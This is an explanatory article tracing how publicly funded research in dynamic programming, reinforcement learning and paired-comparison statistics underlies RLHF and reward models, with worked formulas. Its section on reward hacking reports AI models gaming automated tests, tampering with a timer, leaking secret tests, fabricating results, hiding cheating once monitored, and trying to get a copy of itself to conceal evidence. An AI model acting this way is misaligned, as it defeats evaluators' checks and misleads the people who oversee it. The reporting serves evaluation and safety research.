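# Publicly funded research that AI alignment techniques were later built on

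## Alignment techniques, public research and how the two are linked

AI alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, and of checking that it does. Most of the techniques now in use took shape in the past decade or so, but they rely heavily on far older formulas and ideas from psychology, statistics, control theory, logic and computer science. Governments paid for a good part of that earlier work, usually for reasons unrelated to AI safety.

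People cite this kind of history in arguments about research budgets. After layoffs and cuts at the US National Science Foundation (NSF), Eric Horvitz, Margaret Martonosi, Moshe Vardi and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Keeping the Dream Alive*, an editorial for the computing magazine Communications of the ACM, that "Federal research funding works." They were writing about computing as a whole, including the Internet and smartphones. For alignment, the narrower question is whether the record shows that long-term funding of foundational research has benefited safety. The answer depends on what counts as a link between an old grant and a new technique, because almost anything in computing can be traced to public money if the tracing is loose enough.

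### How developers make a language model

The older lines of research are easiest to see in how language models, the text-predicting programs behind ChatGPT and Claude, are made. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, divides this process into stages that overlap in practice.

Training a language model begins with pretraining, in which developers collect and clean an enormous amount of text, much of it from the web, and train a neural network to predict the next word or piece of a word. A run takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model has learned a great deal from the text but is poor at conversation. Given a question about the capital of France, it may simply continue with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy, as Nathan Lambert (2026) explains in *Reinforcement Learning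 from Human Feedback*, his textbook on the later stages of training. Pretraining builds on research in statistical language processing. In her abstract for the *Special Issue* (2025) of Communications of the ACM on federal funding, the computer scientist Kathleen McKeown writes that the field turned to data-driven methods more than 30 years ago, and she credits NSF money with enabling many of its later changes of direction. Pretraining mostly gives the model its abilities, and most alignment work comes afterwards, although developers can already filter dangerous material out of the training text.

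The next step is fine-tuning on examples. The network still learns by predicting the next word, but the data now consists only of questions followed by good answers, so it learns to answer. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose training method ChatGPT followed with small changes, used about 10,000 examples. Tülu 3, an open model from 2024, used about a million, most of them written by other models. This is supervised learning, in which a learner compares its response with a correct one and reduces the error, so somebody has to know the correct response and write it down.

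For much of what people want from an assistant, nobody can write a rule that scores its answers, but most people can say which of two answers is better. Developers therefore collect these choices and use them to train a reward model, a second network that gives any answer a score. InstructGPT's reward model was trained on comparisons for about 33,000 prompts. The older research behind this method is the statistics of preference, which turns many pairwise judgements into a score for each item. Statisticians applied it to taste tests, among other things. A related field, inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), studies how to infer the reward someone is pursuing from their behaviour.

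The language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The algorithm also applies a penalty that grows as the language model drifts from its starting point, because training on the score without limit ends up exploiting the reward model's errors. The whole process of collecting comparisons, fitting the reward model and training against it is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers also apply reinforcement learning without a human judge, on mathematics or code that a program can check. DeepSeek's R1, the model that popularised this, took about 147,000 chip-hours of such training, roughly 5% of the 2.8 million used to pretrain its base model. Lambert reports that the compute used for these later stages has grown dramatically since. Both methods come from reinforcement learning, the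 study of learning by trial and reward, which Air Force funding helped to revive in the late 1970s.

That is the textbook order, but by 2026 several developers instead trained specialist models first (more than ten for Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra) and then trained one final model to reproduce their skills.

Developers usually surround a finished model with filters that block harmful requests and outputs, and they monitor it after release. Because every safeguard sometimes fails, they stack several across training, deployment and monitoring, a strategy that the November 2025 update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls defence-in-depth. Users still sometimes get harmful answers by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps. Adversarial robustness, a field with roots in the contest between spammers and spam filters, studies such attacks and how to defend against them.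 Another relevant technique is formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system meets its specification for every allowed input. This gives much stronger assurance than passing many tests.

Finally, researchers study what happens inside a network. Nobody wrote its internal values by hand, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that understanding of how networks work internally remains poor. One method, activation patching, replaces an internal value with the value from another run and records how the output changes. Statisticians who study causal inference call this an intervention, because it sets a value from outside instead of observing it vary. Their field goes back to a study of heredity in guinea pigs.

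### Basic research, applied research and the public payers

The standard definitions come from the *Frascati Manual 2015* (2015) of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which governments use to collect research statistics. The manual defines basic research as work done to gain new knowledge "without any particular application or use in view". Applied research also seeks new knowledge, but for a specific practical aim, and experimental development draws on both to make or improve products and processes. The manual divides basic research into pure research, which seeks no economic or social benefit, and oriented research, which is expected to help with some broad class of present or future problems.

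Real projects do not fit these categories neatly. Andrew Barto, who shared the 2024 Turing Award with Richard Sutton for developing reinforcement learning, describes their first grant in *Rediscovering Reinforcement Learning*, published in Communications of the ACM. The Air Force Office of Scientific Research funded the work from 1977 and required only annual reports and a final report. NSF later took over on similar terms. Barto calls the work "purely curiosity-driven", but the project's purpose was to assess a theory of the brain by Harry Klopf, a senior scientist at an Air Force laboratory, including the theory's "prospects for future development", so the OECD's term "oriented" is arguably the better label. The label matters less here than the conditions of the grant, which did not require a device and left two novices (Barto's word) free to follow what they found.

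Barto compares the choice between the two kinds of research to one that every reinforcement learner faces, between exploitation (repeating the action that has worked best so far) and exploration (trying another in case it turns out better). A funder who only exploits never discovers anything new. The analogy explains well why a funder should fund some basic research, but not how much.

The OECD says that development work can inform basic research and that basic research can lead straight to a product, and it explicitly rejects the idea of a fixed sequence from basic research to applied research to product. The US National Academies have for years mapped the movement of ideas in a diagram known as "Tire Tracks", which Communications of the ACM's *Federal Research Investment and Innovation in Information Technology* reproduces. The diagram traces ideas from universities to industry laboratories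 and back, often more than once before a major product appears.

One of the funders, NSF, is the American agency for basic science, created by an Act of 1950. The Air Force and the Navy each run an office that supports university research. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funds riskier research for the military and started the ARPANET, the Internet's forerunner, in the late 1960s. According to the Association of American Universities (AAU), Defense Department support for university AI research goes back to the 1950s. The Department of Agriculture is included because it employed the geneticist Sewall Wright when he worked out an early method of causal inference. It has also funded five AI institutes since 2020. The other funders are public bodies in Europe, Canada and Australia.

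Companies did much of the remaining work. *Innovation Lightbulb*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, gives the usual summary that the private sector largely funded the recent breakthroughs in AI, which built on decades of federal research. InstructGPT fits that pattern, since OpenAI turned existing results into a working method.

### How strong a link can be

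Any claim that public research lies behind an alignment technique needs two kinds of evidence, one about the money and one about the ideas.

The safest evidence of who funded a piece of research is an acknowledgement in the paper, a grant record, or an account by someone who was there. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) covers about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 1998 and 2022, and relies mainly on acknowledgement sections because they identify direct funding with high precision. Such a strict rule produces few false claims but misses grants that nobody wrote down. First-hand accounts fill some of the gaps, but they come from people who received the money. Barto's account appeared in the special issue that *Keeping the Dream Alive* introduced.

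For the ideas, the evidence comes in grades.

Sometimes an alignment technique uses the same formula as the earlier research. In 1952 the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a model of paired comparisons in which every item has a strength p, and a judge prefers item i to item j with probability pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ). Writing each strength as e raised to a score r makes the probability depend only on the difference between the two scores. A difference of 0 gives 50%, a difference of 1 about 73%, and a difference of 2 about 88%. The most common reward model in RLHF uses this formula, with a neural network supplying the scores. People who build reward models call them Bradley–Terry models and cite the 1952 work, so the formula was not rediscovered independently.

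A direct citation without a shared formula is weaker evidence of a link, since authors cite for many reasons. In his 2026 textbook on RLHF, Lambert credits the Air Force scientist Klopf with reintroducing trial-and-error learning. This documents a path from the textbook back to Klopf, but Lambert was writing history and looking for earlier influences. A citation in the paper that introduced a technique, at the step that uses the earlier result, would be stronger evidence.

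Ideas also pass through people. In *Developing the Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, an interview in Communications of the ACM, Sutton recalls finding Klopf's work in the Stanford library, writing to him, and applying at his suggestion to the University of Massachusetts, where Klopf had persuaded the Air Force to fund the project. A citation index would not show this chain. But shared people are weaker evidence of shared content than citations, because researchers work on many subjects. Sutton gives some evidence of shared content when he says that RLHF uses reinforcement learning's tools. In the same interview, he classes language models as learning from human data rather than from experience, which he regards as the heart of his field.

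Resemblance is the weakest evidence that one technique was built on another. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) and reward modelling look similar because both infer a hidden reward from evidence about what people want. Yet Lambert finds little mention of IRL in the literature on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and notes that researchers often treat the two as entirely separate, with different methods and aims. The resemblance is therefore not enough to show that RLHF grew out of IRL. It is a reason to look for a formula, citation or person connecting the two, and a claim of lineage needs at least one of these.

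### Counting the lag

A lag is the number of years between the first publicly funded result in a lineage and its first use in an alignment technique. Reinforcement learning shows that this definition leaves room for interpretation. Its lag could reasonably end in 2017, when Paul Christiano and colleagues trained game-playing agents from people's choices between clips of the agents' behaviour, or in 2022, when InstructGPT brought the method to a widely used language model. There are many more possible start dates.

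| Starting point | Year | Years to 2017 | Years to 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edward Thorndike's book on animal learning | 1911 | 106 | 111 |
| Alan Turing's proposal for a "pleasure-pain" machine | 1948 | 69 | 74 |
| Dynamic programming, at the RAND Corporation | 1950s | 58–67 | 63–72 |
| Air Force funding of the Massachusetts project begins | 1977 | 40 | 45 |
| Barto, Sutton and Charles Anderson's paper on a classic control problem | 1983 | 34 | 39 |
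| Sutton and Barto's textbook | 1998 | 19 | 24 |

Counting only publicly funded work does not settle the starting date. Turing wrote his 1948 proposal as a report for the National Physical Laboratory, a British government institution, but Barto says he and Sutton discovered it in the course of their own work, so it was a forerunner and probably not a source. Dynamic programming, a way of breaking a long decision problem into smaller steps, has a better claim to be the starting point. Its central equation is still used in modern reinforcement learning, which is a link of the highest grade. NSF's *Reinforcement Learning*, the agency's own history of the field, begins in the 1950s with dynamic programming and NSF grants for probability theory, which gives a lag of around 60 years. An agency has some interest in an early start because it lengthens the list of what its grants made possible, though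 a funder worried about slow returns would prefer a later one.

The Massachusetts papers of the early 1980s are the most defensible starting point for this lineage, because both the funding and the chain of ideas are documented. Counting from them gives about 35 years to 2017. The end point could also be earlier. In 2008 a system called TAMER already learned from scores that people gave to its actions, and Lambert counts it among the first approaches resembling modern RLHF. Ending the count there would shorten it by nine years.

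Citations to Barto's work stayed low for a long time before they accelerated, a delay he calls "incubation". He told Axios that there were periods when he could not get any funding (*Pioneers of reinforcement learning named Turing award winners*, 2025).

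## Reinforcement learning, from an Air Force study of neurons to training language models

The oldest equation in reinforcement learning, Richard Bellman's, comes from military planning. In the summer of 1949 Bellman, a Stanford mathematician who had hoped to do number theory, was consulting for the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that worked for the US Air Force. In autobiographical passages reprinted in Dreyfus's *Richard Bellman on the Birth of Dynamic Programming*, he recalls asking a colleague what RAND was interested in. The colleague suggested multistage decision processes, in which each decision changes the options for the next. One early problem came from the analysis of multiple military strikes. Bellman joined the staff in 1953 and stayed until 1965. According to *Richard Bellman at RAND*, a page by INFORMS, the professional society for operations research, he produced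 more than 300 RAND documents.

Bellman said he named his method dynamic programming to hide the mathematics from Secretary of Defense Wilson, who hated the word "research", and that he thought the name was something "not even a Congressman could object to". He dated this to autumn 1950, but Wilson took office only in 1953, so some part of the story is wrong. Much of the history of reinforcement learning rests on recollections like this one, which are better evidence of who funded the work than of why they funded it.

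### The Bellman equation

Bellman's work also produced the Markov decision process (MDP), still the standard way to state a problem in reinforcement learning. An MDP has five parts:

- a set of states s, the situations the system can be in
- a set of actions a
- transition probabilities P(s′|s,a), the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′
- a reward R(s,a), a number the system receives for taking action a in state s
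- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the system got there. The return is the discounted sum of all future rewards, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 on the third step adds 8.1 to the return. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Bellman arrived at this idea when he realised that the solution to a control problem was an instruction for every situation ("a rule telling the decisionmaker what to do") rather than a single list of moves. The value of a state, V(s), is the return a system can expect from that state.

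For the best possible policy, the values satisfy the Bellman equation:

V(s) = maxₐ [ R(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′) ]

The sum runs over all possible next states. A state's value is the immediate reward of the best action plus the discounted average value of the next state. Dynamic programming solves the equation by starting at the end of the problem and working backwards, so that each decision uses values already computed for later stages.

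This guarantees the best policy, but it requires knowing every transition probability and going through every state, usually many times. The number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables, a problem Bellman called the "curse of dimensionality". Backgammon has about 10²⁰ states, and Barto estimated in a 2019 retrospective in AI Magazine that the fastest computers of the early 1990s would have needed over 1,000 years to go through them once.

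### Testing Klopf's theory in Massachusetts

The idea of learning by trial and reward came from psychology, and a few early computer scientists took it up, but by the 1970s it had nearly disappeared from AI. Barto thinks this was partly because of confusion over the word "error". Researchers built supervised learners, which need the correct answer, and described them as learning by trial and error. In the psychologists' sense, a trial-and-error learner never sees the correct answer and only finds out how well it did.

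Harry Klopf, the Air Force scientist whose theory started the Massachusetts project, noticed the loss. According to Chess Programming Wiki's *A. Harry Klopf*, he first published the theory in 1972 as a report of the Air Force Cambridge Research Laboratories, so the Air Force both published the theory and paid to test it. Most biologists thought that living things aim for equilibrium (homeostasis). Klopf proposed that they try to maximize certain internal variables, which he called heterostasis, and that the brain is a goal-seeking system in which each neuron also does this individually.

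The Air Force contract ran from September 1977 to August 1980. Three professors, Michael Arbib, William Kilmer and Nico Spinelli, led the project but let Barto and Sutton, and later Charles Anderson, work largely on their own. By Barto's account in Communications of the ACM, he and Sutton did not keep all of Klopf's theory, but they kept the distinction between evaluating a learner and correcting it, and the goal of maximising the sum of rewards over time.

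The project's final report, *Goal Seeking Components for Adaptive Intelligence* (Barto and Sutton, 1981), gives a more practical purpose than Barto's later phrase about pure curiosity suggests. The contract's objective was to study whether goal-seeking elements could serve as components of machines for "image understanding, speech recognition and decision making". The results were far more modest. One simulated network learned, without a teacher, which response to each pattern earned the most reward, and another used an internal model of its surroundings to search for good actions before trying them. The Air Force accepted the report, although Spinelli admits in the foreword that complex performance in vision, speech and decision support "remains for the future".

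Agencies have since claimed more than their share of the credit. NSF lists a well-known experiment, in which a computer learned to balance a pole on a moving cart, among its examples of NSF-supported research in the 1980s. But Anderson (1986), the dissertation of one of the experiment's three authors, lists three Air Force contracts in its funding statement and no NSF grant. NSF's *AI pioneers Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton win 2024 Turing Award* credits a series of NSF programmes with making Barto's contributions possible and doesn't mention the Air Force. NSF did support the work for longer, and Barto remembers its grants paying for his students after the first project. But the Air Force paid for the risky beginning and was still paying more than a decade later, when Sutton, Barto and Williams (1991) acknowledged grants to Barto from both agencies.

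Few people noticed the research at first. Most AI researchers were then working on expert systems, programs built from hand-written rules. "We had the luxury of being able to be unfashionable," Barto says in Communications of the ACM's *A Rewarding Line of Work*. Sutton wrote the 1998 textbook that spread the field's methods while he was, in his words, an "unpaid, part-time" research scientist at the University of Massachusetts. He and Barto received the Turing Award more than 25 years after the book was published.

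### Temporal-difference learning

The project's most influential algorithm addressed delayed reward. A chess player may win because of a move made thirty turns earlier, and a learner that hears only the final result cannot easily tell which move deserves the credit. Sutton's 1984 dissertation developed temporal-difference (TD) learning, which updates a prediction using the next prediction instead of waiting for the outcome. After moving from state s to state s′ and receiving reward r, the learner changes its estimate as follows:

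V(s) ← V(s) + α [ r + γV(s′) − V(s) ]

The part in brackets is the TD error, the difference between the learner's previous prediction and its new one. The learning rate α sets how far the estimate moves.

Suppose a game always goes through position A, then position B, and then ends in a win worth 1. Let α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, and let the estimates V(A) and V(B) start at 0. In the first game, the move from A to B changes nothing, because there is no reward and V(B) is still 0. The move from B to the win gives a TD error of 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 1, so V(B) rises to 0.5. In the second game, the move from A to B gives a TD error of 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45, so V(A) rises to 0.225 before the game has ended. After many games the estimates settle at 1 for B and 0.9 for A, the values the Bellman equation gives.

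Dynamic programming works backwards from the end, and TD learning gets the same effect by going forwards many times. TD learning also needs no table of transition probabilities, because the learner experiences the transitions. The Massachusetts group did not set out with the connection to dynamic programming in mind, and Barto says it was the one that surprised him most. By 1989, Barto, Sutton and Watkins were presenting reinforcement learning in Bellman's terms in *Sequential Decision Problems and Neural Networks*. The group also found that Arthur Samuel, an IBM engineer, had used a similar method in the 1950s for a program that learned to play checkers. Samuel and Bellman apparently never cited each other, although they worked on closely related mathematics in the same decade.

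The project also helped neuroscience, though not in the way Klopf had predicted. In experiments in the late 1980s and 1990s, Wolfram Schultz found that dopamine neurons fire when an animal gets a reward it did not expect. As the animal learns, the firing shifts to the earlier cue that predicts the reward, much as the TD error moves from B back to A in the example.

At IBM, Gerald Tesauro combined TD learning with a neural network in TD-Gammon, a program that learned backgammon by playing more than a million games against itself and came close to the best human players. It avoided the 1,000-year sweep by learning only from positions that came up in play. Barto's student Robert Crites applied the approach to elevators. In simulation, his controller trained on 60,000 hours of elevator time and beat the best conventional rules the group knew of, but no real building ever used it because Crites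 took an unrelated job as soon as he graduated. Later, DeepMind, which Google had bought in 2014, combined reinforcement learning with much larger networks, and its AlphaGo program beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016.

### Policy gradients and PPO

TD learning estimates how good states are. The other main approach, which matters most for language models, adjusts the policy directly. Ronald Williams of Northeastern University published its basic rule, called REINFORCE, in 1992.

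Let π(a) be the probability that a policy chooses action a, and let R(a) be the reward. The average reward is Σ π(a)R(a), and its gradient (the direction in which to change the policy's parameters to raise it fastest) is Σ ∇π(a) R(a). Because ∇π(a) = π(a) ∇ln π(a), this equals the average, over actions the policy itself takes, of

∇ln π(a) × (R(a) − b)

The number b is a baseline, usually the typical reward. Subtracting it makes the estimate much less noisy without changing its average. The policy acts, and training then makes the action more likely if its reward was above the baseline and less likely if it was below.

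Suppose a policy chooses between two replies with equal probability, using one adjustable score for each. It tries the first and gets a reward of 1 against a baseline of 0.5. With a learning rate of 1, the rule raises the first score by 0.25 and lowers the second by 0.25, which takes the probability of the first reply from 50% to about 62%. The rule doesn't require any information about why the reply earned a 1. The reward can come from a person, a program or another network, which makes the rule suitable for training on human judgement.

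Its weakness is instability. One noisy batch of experience can push the policy so far that it starts to behave badly, and then it collects bad experience to learn from. John Schulman and colleagues at OpenAI proposed a simple remedy in 2017, proximal policy optimization (PPO). Let ρ be the probability of an action under the new policy divided by its probability under the policy that collected the data, and let A be the action's advantage, meaning how much better it turned out than expected. PPO maximises the average of

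min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1−ε, 1+ε) × A )

where clip keeps ρ within the given range and ε is typically 0.2. If an action did well (A = 1) and the new policy already makes it 1.5 times as likely, the objective counts only 1.2, so there is nothing to gain from going further. If an action did badly (A = −1) and the new policy has nevertheless made it 1.5 times as likely, the clip does not apply, the objective is −1.5, and training pulls the policy back. OpenAI tested PPO on simulated robots and Atari games. The usual estimate of A is a weighted sum of TD errors, so Sutton's formula sits inside the algorithm.

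### How a language model fits

To apply all this to a language model, developers treat the prompt and the text written so far as the state, and the next word or piece of a word as the action. The transition is trivial, since the new piece simply joins the text. The reward is zero until the answer ends, and then the reward model scores the whole answer. With the penalty for drifting from the starting model, the full reward is:

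reward = score − β ln( π(answer) / π₀(answer) )

Here π is the model in training, π₀ is the starting model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If training has made an answer 20 times as likely, the logarithm is about 3. With β = 0.1, the penalty is 0.3, and a score of 2.0 becomes 1.7. OpenAI trained InstructGPT this way, using PPO.

The training method determines how much of the older work a modern language model relies on. PPO uses Williams's rule, Bellman's value function and Sutton's TD error. DeepSeek trained R1 with a variant that drops the value function and the TD error but keeps Williams's rule. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, and the group's average reward serves as the baseline. The Massachusetts project's direct contribution to some recent models is therefore smaller than the Turing Award coverage implies, although the project is a large part of the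 reason anyone was working on such methods in 1992.

Public and private money alternated along the way.

| Step | Date | Where | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic programming | From 1949 | RAND | US Air Force |
| Checkers program | 1950s | IBM | IBM |
| Klopf's theory | 1972 | Air Force Cambridge Research Laboratories | US Air Force |
| Pole balancing and TD learning | 1977–1984 | University of Massachusetts | US Air Force, with NSF support later |
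| REINFORCE | 1992 | Northeastern University | Williams held a research grant |
| TD-Gammon | 1992 | IBM | IBM |
| AlphaGo | 2016 | DeepMind | Google |
| PPO | 2017 | OpenAI | Private donors |
| InstructGPT | 2022 | OpenAI | OpenAI and its investors |

Sutton also moved between academia and industry. After his doctorate, he spent nine years at the laboratories of the telephone company GTE, and he later worked at AT&T. He moved to the University of Alberta in 2003, and he describes the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute, one of Canada's three national AI institutes, as instrumental to his prize-winning work.

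### Getting the reward right

Everything above takes the reward as given. That is usually reasonable in control engineering, where much of this mathematics was developed, because an engineer can say exactly what counts as success, such as using the least fuel. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, point out that RLHF adopted the optimisation methods without an equally clear definition of success. People's preferences change and conflict, and a model of them has no clearly best behaviour to converge on. RLHF still assumes that more reward means better behaviour.

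The problem had already appeared in simple reinforcement learning experiments. In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained a simulated cyclist to reach a goal and gave it a small extra reward for getting closer, to speed up learning. Because they did not penalise it for moving away, it learned to ride in circles near the start.

In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved that extra rewards of a certain form never change which policies are best. Each state s gets a number Φ(s), called its potential, and the system receives an extra reward of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for moving from s to s′, where γ is the discount factor. Over a whole run, these rewards cancel except for −Φ of the starting state, which the system cannot affect. The three researchers also proved that any extra reward without this form changes the best policy in some environment.

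A robot two metres from its charger shows the difference, assuming no discounting (γ = 1). If the designer gives a reward of 1 for each metre forward and nothing for going back, the robot can earn 1 per cycle forever by stepping forward and back, which eventually exceeds any reward for arriving. If the potential is instead minus the distance to the charger, a step forward earns 1 and a step back loses 1, so a cycle earns nothing and the robot again does best by going to the charger.

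The theorem shows how a designer can add to a correct reward without spoiling it, but it doesn't help if the reward was wrong to begin with, as it usually is when a score stands in for what people want. Exploiting the difference between the score and what people want is called reward hacking, which Joar Skalse and colleagues formally defined in 2022. Under their definition, a stand-in reward is hackable if switching from one policy to another can raise the average stand-in reward while lowering the average true reward.

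Very few rewards avoid this problem. Suppose a clean fix to a program is worth 3 to the user, an ugly fix 1, and a failed fix 0, while automated tests give 1 to either working fix and 0 to a failure. The tests never score a worse result above a better one, but training on them can still favour the model that is worse for the user. A model that writes a clean fix half the time and fails the other half averages 1.5 for the user and 0.5 on the tests, while a model that always writes ugly fixes averages 1 on both.

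Skalse and colleagues proved that almost every stand-in reward can be hacked. If a system can choose its actions with any probabilities, a stand-in is unhackable only when it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or when one of the two rewards is constant. Otherwise the two rewards will rank some pair of policies in opposite order, because average reward is a linear function of how often a policy does each thing. Useful unhackable stand-ins do exist when the choice is limited to a finite list of policies. The proof shows that a bad switch between policies exists, not that training will find it or that the damage will be large. The penalty for drifting from the starting model makes large damage less likely, but the stand-in remains hackable even close to that model.

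### Reward hacking in 2025 and 2026

Until recently the best-known examples came from games and simulations. That changed when developers began training language models on problems with automatic checks. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl reported in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that by October 2025 developers were training every major general-purpose model with reinforcement learning to improve its reasoning, and that the gains were greatest where answers are easy to verify. An automatic check is a stand-in reward, and a capable model can look for ways to satisfy it without doing the work.

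Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI described such a case in March 2025. A reasoning model being trained on coding tasks learned to make programs quit before the tests could run, in a way that the grader recorded as success. The model often wrote out its intention in its chain of thought, the working it produces before answering, so a second model reading that text caught many of the hacks. When the researchers also penalised the model for writing such thoughts, it learned to show less sign of cheating in the text while continuing to cheat. In June 2025 METR, a non-profit that tests the abilities of advanced models, reported that OpenAI's o3 had tried to cheat in about 30% of its runs on one set of AI research tasks, but in under 1% on a broader set of software tasks. For example, when asked to make a program faster, o3 tampered with the timer.

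A year later, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release and found that it cheated often enough to spoil a measurement. The detected cheating rate was higher than for any public model METR had evaluated with the same basic set-up. METR counts as cheating any attempt to exploit bugs in the test environment or use strategies that the task forbids. In one task the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the contents of the secret tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

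METR was trying to estimate the model's time horizon, meaning the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated the cheating.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
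| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

METR does not regard any of the three as a robust measure of the model's ability. The finding is also limited as evidence about reward hacking, because METR saw what the model did in tests, not what its training rewarded, and it notes that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI's staff had to approve the post before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions. OpenAI also acknowledged "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results" in its own documentation, according to *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026).

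METR nevertheless found it somewhat reassuring that the misbehaviour was so visible. Training against the chain of thought had taught the 2025 model to hide its intentions, and OpenAI had refrained from doing this with the new model. OpenAI had also monitored its internal use of the model closely enough to catch incidents, including attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence. METR would worry more about a later model that showed much less misbehaviour, because it might have learned to avoid detection, and outside tests before release could not distinguish that from a real improvement.

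## Preference learning, from taste tests to reward models

The reward in RLHF comes from a reward model, and most reward models use a formula that came from food research. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the formula in 1952, while working on methods for taste tests at the Virginia Agricultural Experiment Station.

### Measuring taste without a scale

The psychologist Louis Leon Thurstone had tackled a similar problem in 1927. He wanted to measure qualities that people can perceive but instruments can't measure. He supposed that an item produces a sensation whose strength varies around an average, following a normal (bell-shaped) curve. Someone comparing two items picks the one that produces the stronger sensation at that moment. The farther apart the two averages are, the more often people pick the same item, so the split in their choices shows the distance between the averages.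 In the simplest version, a split of 76% to 24% means that the averages are one standard deviation apart.

By 1950 food laboratories were choosing tasters, setting rating scales and analysing results in so many different ways that one group's findings might not match another's. That January the US Department of Agriculture held a three-day conference in Washington to standardise the methods, according to the Bureau of Human Nutrition and Home Economics' *Sensory Methods for Measuring Differences in Food Quality*.

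Bradley (1953), in *Some Statistical Methods in Taste Testing and Quality Evaluation*, described problems with asking tasters to score samples. Some tasters use the whole scale and others only a small part of it. He quoted two food researchers who called such a scale a "rubber yardstick" because a wide gap between two samples shrank whenever they added a third, better one. He thought that when differences are small, scores can give "the appearance of a precision of judgment which does not in fact exist". Choosing the better of two samples is easier and tires the palate less.

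Bradley and Terry treated a comparison between two items as a biased coin flip and extended this to several items by giving each item i a strength pᵢ, so that i beats j with probability pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ). Bradley then showed, crediting a suggestion by the statistician R. A. Fisher, that the same formula follows from Thurstone's model if a logistic curve replaces the normal one. The two curves have nearly the same shape, and in practice the models give very similar results.

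The Department of Agriculture very probably funded the 1952 article. A footnote to the 1953 paper names a contract with the department's Bureau of Agricultural Economics, and the paper lists four reports to the Bureau on statistical methods for taste testing between 1950 and 1952. Bradley and Terry wrote the last three, so they were reporting to the Bureau while preparing the 1952 article. The Navy also supported the research. In *Paired Comparisons* (1982), a report written under an Office of Naval Research contract, Bradley credits the Office with sponsoring much of his work on the subject at Florida State University and earlier in Virginia, but he gives no starting date.

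By the OECD's definitions this was applied research, since the project aimed to improve taste testing. Ernst Zermelo, a German mathematician, had proposed the formula in 1929 for rating chess players, and Lester Ford found it independently in 1957, so even without the Department's money it would almost certainly have been available to anyone training a reward model. The contract more likely made a difference through the methods that Bradley and Terry built around the formula, including printed tables for people without computers and a test of whether judges agree.

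### The pork-roast experiment

The 1952 article included a small experiment, which Bradley used again in 1982. Two judges tasted roasts from pigs raised on three diets, here called A, B and C. Each judge compared every pair of diets five times, for 30 comparisons in all.

| Diet | Judge 1: wins | Judge 1: strength | Judge 2: wins | Judge 2: strength | Pooled wins | Pooled strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
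| A | 1 | 0.0526 | 7 | 0.5324 | 8 | 0.2479 |
| B | 7 | 0.4737 | 5 | 0.2993 | 12 | 0.4268 |
| C | 7 | 0.4737 | 3 | 0.1683 | 10 | 0.3253 |

The fitted strengths are the ones that make the observed choices most probable. This happens when each diet's expected number of wins equals its actual number. To find them, the statistician starts with equal strengths and repeatedly updates each one to

wins ÷ Σ [ comparisons with a rival / (own strength + rival's strength) ]

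where the sum runs over the rivals, and then rescales the strengths to add up to 1. On the pooled data, the first round gives 0.267, 0.400 and 0.333, and further rounds approach the values in the table. Ford proved that the procedure converges.

The pooled strengths imply that diet B beats diet A with probability 0.4268 / (0.4268 + 0.2479) = 0.633. To get the form used in reward models, let each score r be the natural logarithm of the strength, so that B scores −0.851 and A scores −1.395. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by B's strength gives

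1 / (1 + e^−(r_B − r_A))

which is the logistic function, usually written σ, of the difference in scores. The difference is 0.543, and σ(0.543) = 0.633, as before.

The probability of the whole set of choices is the product of the probabilities of the individual choices. Taking the logarithm and changing the sign turns the product into a sum, in which every comparison contributes

−ln σ( r_winner − r_loser )

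Each comparison between A and B adds 0.46 to the sum if B wins and 1.00 if A wins. The most probable strengths are those that make this sum as small as possible. Developers minimise the same quantity, called the loss, when they train a reward model. Bradley and Terry adjusted one number per diet, whereas a reward model uses a neural network to compute the score from the text, so it can score answers that nobody has compared.

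The table also shows how a single score can mislead. The pooled figure for choosing B over A is 63%, but based on the fitted strengths, Judge 1 would choose B 90% of the time and Judge 2 only 36%.

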